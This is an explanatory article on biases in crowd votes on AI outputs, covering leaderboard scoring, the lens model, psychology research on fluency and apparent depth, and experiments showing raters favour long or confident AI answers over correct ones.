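# Biases in crowd votes on AI outputs

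## How crowd votes on AI outputs work, and what counts as a bias

A crowd vote on an AI output is a judgement by a member of the public or a paid rater on something an AI system has written. Public websites and AI developers collect large numbers of these votes and use the totals to rank AI systems and train new ones. Voters respond to how an answer reads as well as to its content, and researchers have spent several years trying to work out how much that matters.

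In an invented example, someone with a column of customer names in an Excel spreadsheet asks two chatbots how to count the cells that are not empty. The first replies with one line, "Use =COUNTA(A:A)." The second gives a heading, a sentence on why accurate counts matter, three numbered steps with the key terms in bold, a tip about keyboard shortcuts, and the formula =COUNT(A:A). The first answer is right. COUNT only counts cells that contain numbers, so it returns zero on a column of names. A reader who knows Excel will spot the error, but one who doesn't may well prefer the second answer because it looks like a page from a good manual.

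### The formats and what happens to the totals

Choosing between the two Excel answers is a pairwise vote, in which a person states a preference between two outputs. The best-known collector of pairwise votes is Arena, a public website that university researchers opened in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed systems answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who can't decide can keep chatting before they vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks people only to compare answers because it is hard to hold thousands of different people to one grading rubric. The site shows the systems' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast once a visitor knows the names. Some tools also ask how strong the preference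 is. NVIDIA gives annotators a five-step scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with separate buttons for rejecting both outputs or skipping the pair.

A numerical rating gives each output its own score. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, up to four systems answered the same opening prompt, and the participant who wrote it scored every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of those scores from 1,396 people. The median gap between the best and worst answer in a conversation was 52 points, so participants did use a wide range of the scale. One person's 70 may be another's 50, which is a good reason to compare scores only within a conversation, as the paper does.

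In an up or down vote, a user clicks a thumb button under a single chatbot reply. The user sees no other answer to compare it with, so they can only judge it against what they expected. The vote count therefore reflects users' expectations and the habits of the minority who vote, as well as the quality of the replies.

Crowd votes can be used both to rank AI systems and to train them. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters that their votes shape its public leaderboards and that the company passes some of their feedback to developers, who can use it to build better models. To train on votes, developers commonly fit a reward model, a second AI model that learns to predict which output people will prefer. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same votes for both ranking and training. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same starting model, and people voted on the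 results at a conference in San Francisco and online. The researchers ranked the ten assistants, then gave each agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days of training time. A mistaken vote on a leaderboard places a system slightly too high or too low, whereas in training it pushes the model to produce more outputs like the one wrongly preferred.

### Voters who use the system and voters who look on

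An interacting voter wrote the prompt or held the conversation and then votes on it. An observing voter sees a fixed text or transcript and cannot prompt the system. Arena's voters and PRISM's participants are interacting voters, while a paid rater who works through a file of other people's chats is an observing one. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between a "first-person" and a "third-party" perspective. The study recorded 1,015 sessions in which people worked with four language models on tasks such as crosswords and summaries. How well a model did on tests of its output alone did not reliably predict how well it served the people using it, and even the weakest model on those tests could match or beat the others in use.

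The observer doesn't know the private purpose behind the question. In the Excel example, the user knows that the column holds names, but an onlooker who reads only the question does not, and the two formulas return the same count for a column that holds only numbers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied messages that software developers write to an AI assistant. Its annotators labelled how satisfied the user seemed, because its protocol describes the correctness of the output as "extremely challenging to evaluate" without a full grasp of the user's intent and task. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported in their own texts with the labels that outside readers gave, and the outside readers did poorly. That experiment concerned feelings, not AI answers, but a user's purpose is hidden from an onlooker in much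 the same way.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) is closer to crowd voting. It tests AI agents that operate a computer. A language model plays a user with a specific need, and two people outside the conversation rate the agents' work. The simulated user, which can check the work against the full need, distinguishes successful from failed work better than the outside raters do. Because the user is simulated, this is evidence about the value of knowing the full need, but little evidence about how well human users apply that knowledge.

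An observer also cannot ask a follow-up question. Asking "Will this count text as well?" would probably have exposed the wrong formula. Interacting voters can ask follow-ups but mostly don't, so they differ less from observers in this respect than it seems. Chiang and colleagues report an average of 1.3 turns per Arena conversation, so most votes must have followed a single exchange. Visitors to Huang and colleagues' site could draw a ready-made question from a bank. Those who did could still ask follow-ups but, like observers, had no purpose of their own to check the answer against.

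An observer usually cannot try the answer out, whereas someone with the spreadsheet can paste in =COUNT(A:A) and see within seconds whether it works. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the value of such trials using AI judges rather than people. The judges' verdicts on web applications were closer to human preferences when they had records of someone operating the application. A reward model that learned only from those records did about as well as one that learned from the source code.

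An observer who can't make any of these checks may fall back on a general impression. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked outside raters to score fixed transcripts on many separate qualities and found that many of the scores reflected a single overall judgment.

Onlookers don't always judge worse than the person who wrote the prompt. Chiang and colleagues gave 160 Arena battles to graduate students who had not written the prompts. The students fact-checked the answers with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with each other in 79% to 90% of cases and with the original voters in 73% to 83%. The researchers attributed most of that difference to original voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. An onlooker with time and a search engine can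 therefore catch things the original voter missed, and the onlookers most at risk of judging badly are those who only read the answers.

### From votes to scores

Arena and many similar sites rank systems with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per system. Each system has a strength, θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

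$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The odds that A wins, meaning its probability of winning divided by its probability of losing, are then e^(θ_A − θ_B). A computer finds the strengths θ that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Adding the same amount to every θ doesn't change the predictions, so the analyst sets the zero point by convention.

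Leaderboards rarely print θ. They print points, on a scale borrowed from Elo ratings in chess. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between AI-designed objects, gives the conversion as R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ. Put that into the formula above and it becomes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means win odds of ten to one. For a lead of 100 points, the odds are 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, so the stronger system should get about 64% of the votes (1.78 / 2.78). *GenAI Arena* (2024) gives the same calculation for ratings of 1200 and 1100.

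| Lead in points | Win odds | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

These leads are smaller than they look on a leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena*, the site's launch post (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), published the first rankings of nine systems, based on about 4,700 votes. The top system had 1169 points and the last had 858. By the formula, the last system should still have won about one in seven votes against the top one.

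That first table used the original Elo method, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but most language models stay fixed after release. Late in 2023, Arena moved to Bradley-Terry, which treats all the votes as one batch and ignores their order, and the ratings became more stable.

The conversion also works backwards, which helps in judging how large a bias is. Suppose two systems are equally accurate, but voters' liking for bold type tips the split to 55–45 in favour of one of them. The odds are 55/45, or 1.22, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.22 is about 35 points. The basic Bradley-Terry model has no term for the reason behind a vote, so those 35 points look exactly like 35 points of better answers. (Style control, an extension that Arena uses, adds terms for features such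 as length and bold type.)

### Bias relative to what?

Nothing so far shows that voters are wrong to like bold type. Clear layout helps people find the answer faster, and a writing teacher would be right to give it a higher mark.

A bias is an influence on votes that does not come from the quality the organisers want to measure, so that quality has to be named before a vote can be called biased. Arena mostly does not name one. It asks voters which answer "best fits your needs", and a welcome message from when the site was called LMArena read, "You decide. Everyone votes differently". A visitor who votes for an answer because they like bullet points has therefore done what the site asked. The same vote is biased if a newspaper reads the leaderboard as a ranking of accuracy, or if a developer trains on the votes hoping to get more accurate answers.

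Social scientists discuss this as construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it captures. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, count weak construct validity among the main faults of current AI evaluations. One of their examples is a test that may perfectly detect manipulative language in a chatbot's reply but doesn't measure whether the language changed anyone's decision. Similarly, a vote count can be a poor measure of which system knows more, even if it accurately records what people chose.

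Voters who reward fluent prose are partly rewarding something people say they want, which supports a fairly generous view of style. Before they saw any answers, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various attributes of an AI's responses from 0 to 100. In the sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, fluency averaged 86.8, just behind factuality at 88.7 and helpfulness at 89.6. But participants rated each attribute separately and never had to choose between them. The ratings therefore don't show how much error people would accept in exchange for good prose, which is the trade-off at issue in the Excel vote.

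### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model in the 1940s to describe such judgements. In this model, a person cannot see the quality they care about and infers it from cues they can see. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a typical study, in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each patient would live. The cues came from the slides, and the true value was the number of months each patient survived. For a vote on AI answers, the hidden quality might be correctness, and the cues include length, headings, vocabulary and tone.

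*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, defines three correlations that describe such a judgement. Ecological validity is the correlation between a cue and the truth. Cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the person's judgement. For a good judge, these two are about equal for each cue. Achievement is the correlation between the judgement and the truth.

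If a surface cue does predict which answers are better, relying on it is sensible and does not make the vote biased, even though the cue will sometimes mislead. For example, if answers that describe the limits of their own Excel formula are right more often, a reader who doesn't know Excel should favour them.

A misleading cue changes a judgement but is unrelated to the truth. For example, *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that human raters thought AI writing was better when the text appeared on the screen at medium speed than when it appeared quickly or slowly. Display speed has no bearing on the quality of a text, so any effect it has on the ratings is an error. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.02, or about 2% of the variation in ratings after setting aside the other factors.

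*Represented but misread* (2026) measures both how well cues track the truth and how much judges rely on them, though its judges are language models and human voters may behave differently. The models had to tell which reviews were truthful. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, they all took long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue had a correlation of only .03 with the truth. They ignored the most informative single cue, the use of first-person pronouns, which had a correlation of −.33.

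People also value some cues for themselves. Someone reading on a phone may want a short answer because it is short, without treating its length as a sign of whether it is right. Brevity is then part of the answer's quality, at least for that reader, and the question of validity in the lens model does not apply.

The same feature can affect votes in different ways. Length can be a fair sign that an answer is complete, padding that makes it look expert, or simply what the reader wanted. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine how the voter would choose if they knew the truth about each answer. Suppose an Excel user votes for a well-formatted answer whose formula wrongly returns zero. If the user would change their vote after learning this, they had taken the layout as a sign of correctness. If both formulas work and the user still chooses the answer with numbered steps, the vote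 reflects a preference for that format.

Validity also depends on the setting. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* follows Brunswik in treating the link between cue and quality as a fact about a particular environment, so relying on a cue can work in one setting and fail in another. Among human writers, polished and well-organised prose plausibly goes with knowledge of the subject, since both take effort. A chatbot can write polished prose just as easily when its facts are wrong. Readers who judge its answers as they would a person's may be giving polish too much weight.

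Voting records show which features are associated with winning, which is cue utilisation, one side of the lens model. To learn whether bold type misleads people, helps them or merely pleases them, a researcher also has to check which answers were correct.

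## Psychology experiments on fluency, brevity and apparent depth

Psychology experiments can help explain why some features win votes, because researchers can change how a text reads without changing its claims. Most of the relevant experiments did not involve AI, but their participants were in much the same position as observing voters. The experiments had no comparison group that could ask questions, so they don't show how much difference asking would make.

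### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency, the feeling that a text is easy to take in, has many sources. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list contrast between print and background, typeface, legibility of handwriting, clarity of a recording and familiarity of a speaker's accent. Alter and Oppenheimer argued in a 2009 review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*, that very different sources of ease have similar effects on judgement. For example, a statement seems truer if it is clearly printed, if its words are easy to pronounce or if the reader has just been thinking about a related topic.

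In the best-known experiment on clear print, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white background, either in blue or red, which stood out clearly, or in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones at chance level.

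The colour of a sentence has no bearing on geography, so in the terms of the lens model it is a misleading cue. The effect was small, with a d of 0.13. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual judgements spread.)

Repetition has a larger effect. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies in 2010 and found an effect size of d = 0.49. The usual explanation again involves ease. A repeated statement takes less effort to process, and a reader who doesn't remember seeing it before takes that ease as a sign that it is true.

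People can at least partly unlearn the habit of treating ease as a sign of truth. In two experiments, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falseness instead, though participants learned this less readily when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Someone who regularly finds errors in polished AI answers might therefore stop trusting polish, but voters who never find out which answers were wrong don't get this training.

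*Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) points out that ease of processing affects liking as well as belief. A voter could therefore vote for the easier of two texts without believing it more.

It would be unwise to assume that voters check a badly written answer more thoroughly than a smooth one. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments in which difficulty made people more careful. People who read a degraded font, or who furrowed their brows while working, relied less on first impressions, and in one experiment they did better on logic problems. The most famous of the four experiments used maths puzzles in a hard-to-read font. In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined it with 16 attempts to repeat it and reported that the font had no effect on how many puzzles people solved.

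### Needlessly long words

Many writers expect long words to make them look clever. In a poll reported in Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less intelligent*, most of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to changing the words in an essay for this reason. Oppenheimer (2006) tested this expectation in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* by varying the complexity of texts in three experiments. Readers judged a writer to be less intelligent when the text was more complex.

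In one experiment, Oppenheimer simplified the abstract of a sociology dissertation by replacing every word of nine or more letters with the second-shortest alternative in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In another, he replaced simple words with showy ones, and Neatorama's *The consequence of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity is that you wind up sounding like a moron* (2009) reports that there were 71 student judges.

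The students in Oppenheimer's study were judging the writer, whereas a voter comparing two chatbots is judging the answers. A reader can think an author pompous and still believe what they wrote. The result is therefore good evidence that unnecessary long words make a poor impression, but weaker evidence that an answer containing them would lose a vote on accuracy.

### Brevity

Brevity saves effort, but there is also a reason to count it as part of a text's quality. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people can understand each other because they expect each other to cooperate. Part of this cooperation is the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. When someone asks for an Excel formula, a reply with just the formula follows the maxim. If the reply adds a paragraph on why accurate counts matter, the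 reader has to work out whether the paragraph bears on their problem.

A reply can also break the maxim by saying too little, which is hard for an observing voter to judge without knowing the user's purpose.

*Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000) found that people judged unfamiliar sayings to describe human behaviour more accurately when they rhymed. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, the researchers collected 30 rhyming sayings and made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" ended in "riches" instead. About 100 people took part, according to Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*. The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers warned participants to separate a saying's sound from its claim. A voting site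 could give its voters a similar warning about style, which might help a little.

Both versions of each saying were about the same length, however, so the experiment provides evidence about rhyme but very little about brevity. An earlier paper by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) describes more relevant research, in which American students judged a familiar saying about opposites attracting to be more accurate than "People with divergent interests and personalities tend to be drawn to one another". The proverb is much shorter, but the students had also heard it many times, and familiarity alone could produce the result.

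People tend to rate explanations more favorably when they are longer. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that gave the phenomenon a label that explained nothing. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) padded short explanations of psychological findings with words that contributed nothing. Undergraduates and online workers (322 by the paper's abstract, 381 by its method section) then rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12.

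These experiments suggest that readers often don't value brevity in explanations they read on someone else's behalf. Grice's maxim, which describes what a cooperative speaker should do, gives them a good reason to value it.

### Sentences that sound profound

Apparent depth is the impression that a text is profound or expert, whether or not it is. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues studied it in isolation in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), using sentences with normal grammar but no intended meaning. The sentences came from two websites that combine buzzwords at random, one of which takes its words from tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra. A typical sentence is "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." In the first study, 280 Canadian undergraduates rated ten such sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was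 2.6, and 27% of participants had an average rating above 3.

The set-up made generous ratings likely. The instructions said that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked participants to think about what each might mean, and four of the five points on the scale indicated at least some profundity. But another of the studies shows that the set-up cannot fully explain the ratings. Its 114 online participants also rated popular motivational quotations and mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The mundane statements averaged 1.44, so participants were willing to use the bottom of the scale. The quotations averaged 3.05. The pseudo-profound set, which now mixed random sentences with Chopra's own vague tweets, averaged 2.72, about four-fifths of the way from the mundane statements to the quotations.

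People who did well on tests of reflection and verbal ability were the least taken in. Among the undergraduates, ratings of the random sentences correlated at −.37 with vocabulary scores and at −.33 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of word problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Religious participants gave higher ratings, as did people who took statements like "A rock lives for a long time" literally. In a later study, believers in the paranormal also gave higher ratings. These correlations are moderate, so plenty of people must have departed from the pattern.

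All four studies found that reflective people were less impressed by empty sentences, but there is less evidence that they were better at telling empty sentences from meaningful ones. They might simply be harder to impress. The study with motivational quotations suggested that they could tell the difference. Scores on reasoning problems had a correlation of −.33 with ratings of the empty sentences, but only −.12 (not statistically significant) with ratings of the quotations. The last study, with 232 people, was less clear. Better reasoners gave slightly lower ratings to both kinds of sentence, and reasoning scores had a correlation of just .10 with the gap between the two ratings.

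Pennycook and colleagues quote the anthropologist Dan Sperber to explain why empty sentences can seem profound: readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". A reader who can't find the meaning has to decide whether the fault is theirs or the sentence's. Pennycook and colleagues expected reflective people to be more likely to blame the sentence.

### Neuroscience that explains nothing

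Most AI answers have some content, so a closer parallel than meaningless sentences is a real explanation with irrelevant expertise added. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues studied this in 2008, in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. One of their 18 items concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Half the explanations also had a line about brain scans and the frontal lobes that added nothing to the logic.

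The experiments involved 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that untrained people and students gave the bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

In a 2015 follow-up, Weisberg and colleagues showed that length was not the whole cause. When they matched the explanations for length, including neuroscience still raised satisfaction from 0.11 to 0.34. Another study in the paper is the closest in this literature to a pairwise vote by observers. About 260 people read a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one or "both are equal".

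| Which explanations mentioned neuroscience | Trials on which people chose the good explanation |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

The remaining 48% of choices in the last row include ties, so people picked the bad explanation on fewer than 48% of trials. The drop also came mostly from undergraduates. Among the online workers, results did not differ reliably between trials where only the bad explanation mentioned the brain and trials where neither did. In 84% of the reasons that referred to the brain, participants counted it in the explanation's favour.

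Attempts to repeat the 2008 result have mostly succeeded, but with enough exceptions to make its size uncertain. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that replications had largely failed up to then. Their own two experiments suggested that neuroscience persuades people when it supports what they already believe. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average effect of 0.25 on a scale almost identical to d. They also found signs of publication bias, where studies with positive results are more likely to be published, so the true average may be lower. Results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.22) to a large one (0.72). The effect was stronger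 on ratings of satisfaction and understanding than on jury verdicts or judgements of how convincing an explanation was.

Later work has largely failed to support a 2008 finding that a picture of a brain made an article more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found a pooled effect close to zero. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that brain images have undue influence. They add that people ought to find a picture persuasive if it carries relevant information.

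The most recent replication, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), had mixed results. Its 887 participants, German biology and biochemistry students tested between 2008 and 2022, all rated versions of the curse-of-knowledge item on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the neuroscience added, the reverse of the expected effect.

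Väth and colleagues then published an analysis plan and ran an online study with all 18 items and 430 people, from those who had not finished school to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and this effect weakened as expertise rose. Unlike the 2008 study, this one found no sign that bad explanations benefited more than good ones. Ratings differed about as much between items as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with only a few items could easily give misleading results. Expertise did not guarantee good judgement, as some experts gave circular explanations two or three points out of three.

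### How large these effects would be in a vote

A value of d can be turned into an approximate share of votes. If two sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that a random rating from the higher set beats a random rating from the lower one is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Treating P as a share of pairwise votes then gives a lead in leaderboard points.

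| What differs between the texts | d | Share of votes | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding (Weisberg and colleagues) | 0.12 | 53% | 25 |
| Clearly visible colour (Reber and Schwarz) | 0.13 | 54% | 25 |
| Irrelevant neuroscience (Bennett and McLaughlin) | 0.25 | 57% | 50 |
| A good explanation instead of a circular one (Weisberg and colleagues) | 0.41 | 61% | 80 |
| Repetition (Dechêne and colleagues) | 0.49 | 64% | 95 |

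The two values of d for Weisberg and colleagues were calculated from the averages and standard deviations in their paper. The conversion is rough because it compares ratings from different people, whereas a voter sees both texts together. Seeing both may strengthen the effect, since Bennett and McLaughlin found that neuroscience made more difference when the same people judged material with and without it.

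On these figures, padding or irrelevant neuroscience has less effect than a real difference in quality, but it could still change a ranking. The nine systems in Arena's first table were only about 39 points apart on average.

### Where the effects conflict

Fluency and apparent depth can push a judgement in opposite directions. Long words make a text harder to read, which should count against it, but they may also make it look expert. Oppenheimer's readers penalised long words, but Weisberg and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eriksson in which mathematical jargon made research look better.

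One experiment helps to reconcile these findings. Weisberg and colleagues wrote some explanations with plain terms such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and others with technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". About 170 people rated them. The technical terms made no difference, and the two neuroscience versions together averaged 0.29, against −0.03 for explanations with no neuroscience. Mentioning the brain was enough to raise the ratings, at least for this subject, so a writer can gain the authority of a science without using its technical terms.

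The pseudo-profound sentences are similar. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" takes a second or two to read but is hard to explain. Text that is easy to read but hard to interpret may benefit from both effects, and chatbots can write a great deal of it.

Brevity could also help or hurt an answer. A one-line answer should benefit from being quick to read, but it has little room for reasons, and the padding experiment suggests that readers may mistake extra words for substance. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the reader can already see that the answer is correct.

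### Predictions for a reader who cannot ask

The experiments used trivia, student essays, proverbs and short explanations, so the predictions below about votes on AI answers involve some guesswork.

If fluency affects votes, ease of reading should sway observing voters most when they know little about the subject. They can't get more evidence by asking "what do you mean by that?", so they have little to go on except how the answer reads. Interacting voters can ask, but most on Arena don't, and those who don't should have no advantage over observers. An answer that states its conclusion in a heading, again in the text and once more at the end may also gain some credibility through repetition. This prediction is more speculative because it assumes that repetition within a single answer works like repetition across a long list of statements.

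Apparent depth should depend even more on whether readers can ask what a sentence means. If they ask, whoever wrote a vague sentence has to replace it with a definite claim, which the readers can then judge. An observer, who can't ask, may credit the sentence with a meaning it doesn't have. Vague or irrelevantly technical answers should therefore do better with observers than with people who press for an explanation, and worst with experts and reflective readers.

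Observers could prefer either longer or shorter answers than users do. A user who asked for a formula knows when one line is enough, while an observer can't tell whether a short answer is complete and can't ask for the missing reason. That should make observers favour longer answers. But observers who have dozens of pairs to judge and no use for any of the answers also have a good reason to prefer shorter ones.

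## Experiments that change the style of AI text and hold the content fixed

Since 2023, several research groups have produced two or more versions of an AI answer that differed in one feature and compared people's judgements of them. Psychologists had earlier run similar experiments on trivia and short explanations. These experiments give better evidence of cause than voting records, where the longer answer may also come from the better system.

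Almost all the raters were observing voters, and most were paid online workers.

### Factual errors against shortness and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct and about 100 words long. Others had one minor factual error, several minor errors, several major ones, or the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each of these six kinds also came in a version of about 50 words. The researchers read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

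The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji collected 5,280 pairwise votes, with ties allowed, from 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, voted on a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4 and an early Claude model also judged the pairs. Wu and Aji then gave each kind of answer an Elo rating, as if it were a competing system.

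| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling mistakes, about 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

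In the crowd's votes, several major errors lowered a long correct answer's rating by 66 points, while halving its length lowered it by 121. By the Elo formula, a long answer full of major errors would beat a short correct one in about 58% of the crowd's votes. In the experts' votes, the short correct answer would win about 69% of the time. But each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' votes, so the ratings from those votes could easily be off by 50 points.

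Careless voting probably explains part of the crowd's result. Random clicks pull every rating towards the starting value of 1000, and the crowd's ratings covered a much narrower range than the experts'. Wu and Aji made workers wait 20 seconds before voting, but most people need more than 40 seconds to read two 100-word answers. Random clicking cannot produce a preference for long answers, but glancing could, because a worker can see which answer is longer without reading closely enough to notice errors.

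Wu and Aji suspected that a single vote mixes too many qualities, so they repeated the experiment with separate votes on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's judgements. In the single vote, it had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, 1206 to 1096. On accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher, 1158 to 993.

Crowd workers did no better when asked to judge accuracy separately. On accuracy alone, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955, which amounts to a 51–49 split. A separate question about accuracy helps only voters who can find the errors and make the effort to do so.

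These judging models date from 2023, so the GPT-4 figures are an outdated guide to AI judges. The crowd result may be more relevant today, although voters now probably see few errors as blatant as Floga.

### Confident wording

A false statement can also be worded more or less confidently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models of that year hidden instructions about tone. One instruction was to answer assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", and another was to answer cautiously and with uncertainty. Two others were to use complex, technical language and to use short words suited to a child.

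The models wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Paid workers marked errors in the texts and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The figures below exclude texts in which the model refused the request.

| Version | Crowd reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
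|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple wording | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex wording | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd reported too few errors in every version, and the shortfall was largest for the assertive texts. Workers also judged the cautious texts the least accurate of the five versions, when they were probably the most accurate. In lens model terms, workers took confidence as a sign of accuracy, although in these texts it was, if anything, a sign of inaccuracy. That last point is uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 texts per version, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance.

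Complex wording did not hide errors in the same way. The crowd reported about as many errors in complex texts as in simple ones, though the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex texts.

A separate group of workers rated the overall quality of the texts from 1 to 5, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with a third group's ratings of assertiveness. This could mean readers reward a confident tone, or that good answers tend to sound confident. The cautious texts got the lowest quality ratings, which favours the first explanation. But they also tended to be shorter, and some readers may have wanted more detail.

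To test whether workers in this study were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Once they decided an answer was bad, they seem to have found fault with all of it. Müller and colleagues saw much the same in ratings of recommender systems. This may explain why a separate question about accuracy did not help Wu and Aji's crowd.

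Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied confidence more directly. In their second experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The explanations opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates when the phrase was more confident, whether the answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

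It is usually sensible to trust an answer less when the person giving it says "I'm not sure". In this experiment, however, the phrase gave no information about accuracy, because the researchers had attached all three phrases to each answer regardless of how likely it was to be right.

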